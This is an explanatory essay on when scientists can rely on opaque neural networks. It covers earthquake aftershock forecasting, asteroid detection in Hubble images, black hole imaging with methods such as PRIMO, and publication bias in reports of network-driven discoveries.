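Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out." This is a little harsh, because the designers didn't put in the law that came out. Still, the framework probably mattered a lot. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained without it also predicted orbits well, but a formula search on its forces produced nonsense.

Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish verifying that a network has learned a concept people already have in mind from discovering a new one. The gravity study was mostly verification, because every physicist knows Newton's law and could easily recognise it. If the search had produced an unfamiliar formula, physicists would have had to test it on moons, comets or other stars before calling it a law.

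### When a network only suggests where to look

Duede argues that opacity matters much less when scientists use a network to decide what to investigate. Philosophers have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they show that an idea is right. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and nobody needs to understand the dream to check the chemistry. Duede thinks scientists can likewise use a network's output without understanding the network, as long as the final claim has independent support.

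The knot theorem is one of his examples. Another is a 2018 study in which DeVries and colleagues trained a network to forecast where aftershocks follow an earthquake. They divided the ground into blocks 5 kilometres across. The usual measure for such forecasts is the chance that a block with an aftershock is rated higher than a block without one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85.

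The researchers then compared the network's forecasts with quantities that geologists could already calculate. Three measures of stress in the ground, which earlier theories had neglected, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Duede says that a theory using these measures must be judged by its physics and its own predictions, whether or not the network represents stress internally.

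In 2019 Mignan and Broccardo reported that a statistical model with two adjustable numbers did as well as the network, which had more than 13,000. The network's high score was therefore not a sign that it had found something complicated, though the hint about stress may still have been useful.

Duede's argument would also cover a feature that researchers find inside a network. Suppose a network trained on DNA has a feature that is active on genes involved in repairing cells and on a stretch of DNA with no known function. Biologists could guess that this stretch helps with repair, delete it from some cells, and compare how well those cells and unaltered ones recover from damage. If the altered cells recovered worse, the experiment would support the guess even if the label researchers had given the feature turned out to be wrong.

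The argument depends on how well people can check a network's suggestion. Mathematicians can settle a question about knots with a proof. A theory about aftershocks is harder to check, because if researchers chose it to match a network's forecasts, it will do well on the earthquakes that trained the network, so they need to test it on different ones. Opacity is also a practical problem when tests are slow, because a laboratory that can run only five experiments a year would benefit from knowing which of a network's hundred suggestions come from a quirk of the data.

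### When the output is part of the evidence

Images are one of the main pieces of evidence for astronomers who photograph black holes, so they can't treat an image as only a suggestion. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world into something like a single dish the size of the Earth. The dishes cover only a few points of that imaginary surface, so many different images fit the data.

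In a simple version of the problem, the only measurement of two neighbouring patches of sky is their total brightness, which is 10. They might be 5 and 5, or 9 and 1. A program that favours smooth images will produce 5 and 5. If the true values are 9 and 1, the equal brightness in the image will have come from the program rather than the sky.

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) ask when astronomers could trust an opaque method to produce images of black holes. The Event Horizon Telescope's official imaging papers had not used machine learning, but astronomers face some pressure to adopt it. The telescope observes for about a week a year, and its 2025 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 used data from 2021. A planned extension would observe for about three months a year at first, and later year-round.

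Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope, and researchers used their answers to train a network. The network then found 2,487 more possible trails, and the scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Nobody knew how the network recognised a trail, but that hardly mattered because experts could look at each one. This check was necessary, since about a third of the finds were not confirmed. However, it can't reveal trails that the network missed, which would matter to anyone who wanted to count asteroids.

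Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for relying on such methods:

| Condition | What astronomers should do |
|---|---|
| Varied training data | Include a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities |
| Tracking of bias | Study how choices in the method and its training data could affect the results |
| Tests on familiar ground | Try the method first where other methods have already given answers |
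| Robustness | Check that independent methods give the same result |

They require the first two of any method. The third lets astronomers use an opaque method to monitor black holes they have already imaged, at about the same level of detail. The fourth applies when a method goes beyond what anyone has seen.

A cosmology study shows why training data matter. A model trained on simulated galaxies could estimate the density of matter in a whole simulated universe from one galaxy, to within about 10%, but it failed on galaxies from a different simulation program. It had apparently learned something about the first program, but the researchers couldn't easily find out what because the model was opaque.

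Black hole imaging could run into the same problem. One recent method, PRIMO, learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots which patterns tend to occur together and used them to fill in gaps in the data. It produced an image of M87's black hole about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO isn't a deep network, and Doboszewski and Elder worry more about the simulations than about the method's own workings, which they don't consider especially opaque.

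Astronomers compared simulations of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way with eleven facts from observation, and none matched all of them. Six seemed to match all eleven at first, but each failed at least one test when the researchers ran it for longer. The astronomers can't tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong or the calculations are too coarse. A method trained on these simulations could inherit their mistakes, and explaining how the method works would not correct them. The simulations of M87's black hole fit the observations better. In tests, PRIMO also recovered images after training on patterns of random noise, though it needed more patterns.

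Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers don't need to understand a network's inner workings if they can check its results independently. The value of such a check depends on how independent it is. If two methods each produce a false ring 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will do so only 1% of the time. But if both learned about the ring from the same simulations, they might be wrong together nearly 10% of the time, and their agreement would be very weak evidence that the ring is real.

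Sharper images are even harder to check, because older methods can confirm that PRIMO's ring is in the right place but can't confirm details too fine for them to show. PRIMO's developers say that details finer than a certain limit can't come from the data.

None of this conflicts with Beisbart, because an image can be reliable without explaining what it shows. Astronomers could be sure that a black hole has a bright ring and still not know why one side is brighter than the other. They use the simulations to explain the difference, but they can't yet account for the simulations' failures for the Milky Way's black hole.

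### What successful cases can show

The knot theorem is enough to show that an opaque network can help people find new mathematics. But one case can't show how often networks help, and published cases are a poor guide to that.

If 100 teams train networks on mathematical puzzles and only the five that are led to a theorem publish, the method will appear to work every time. The other 95 may have followed false leads for months, or found that the network relied on something trivial. To estimate the real success rate, researchers would have to record each suggestion before testing it and report all the results. They would also need to compare the networks with simpler methods, a comparison that made the aftershock network look less impressive.

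Philosophers also choose examples to illustrate an argument. Sullivan picked three networks with very different amounts of linking evidence, and Duede picked two in which the final claim didn't depend on the network. These choices are reasonable for showing that a distinction is real, but they can't show how most scientists use networks.

The successes also come from problems that people already knew a lot about. The mathematicians had named every input, Lemos and colleagues already had the concept of force, and the astronomers who checked asteroid trails could recognise one by eye. A network trained on something that nobody understands well, such as the causes of schizophrenia, would offer more to discover, but people would have fewer ways to recognise a discovery or notice a mistake.
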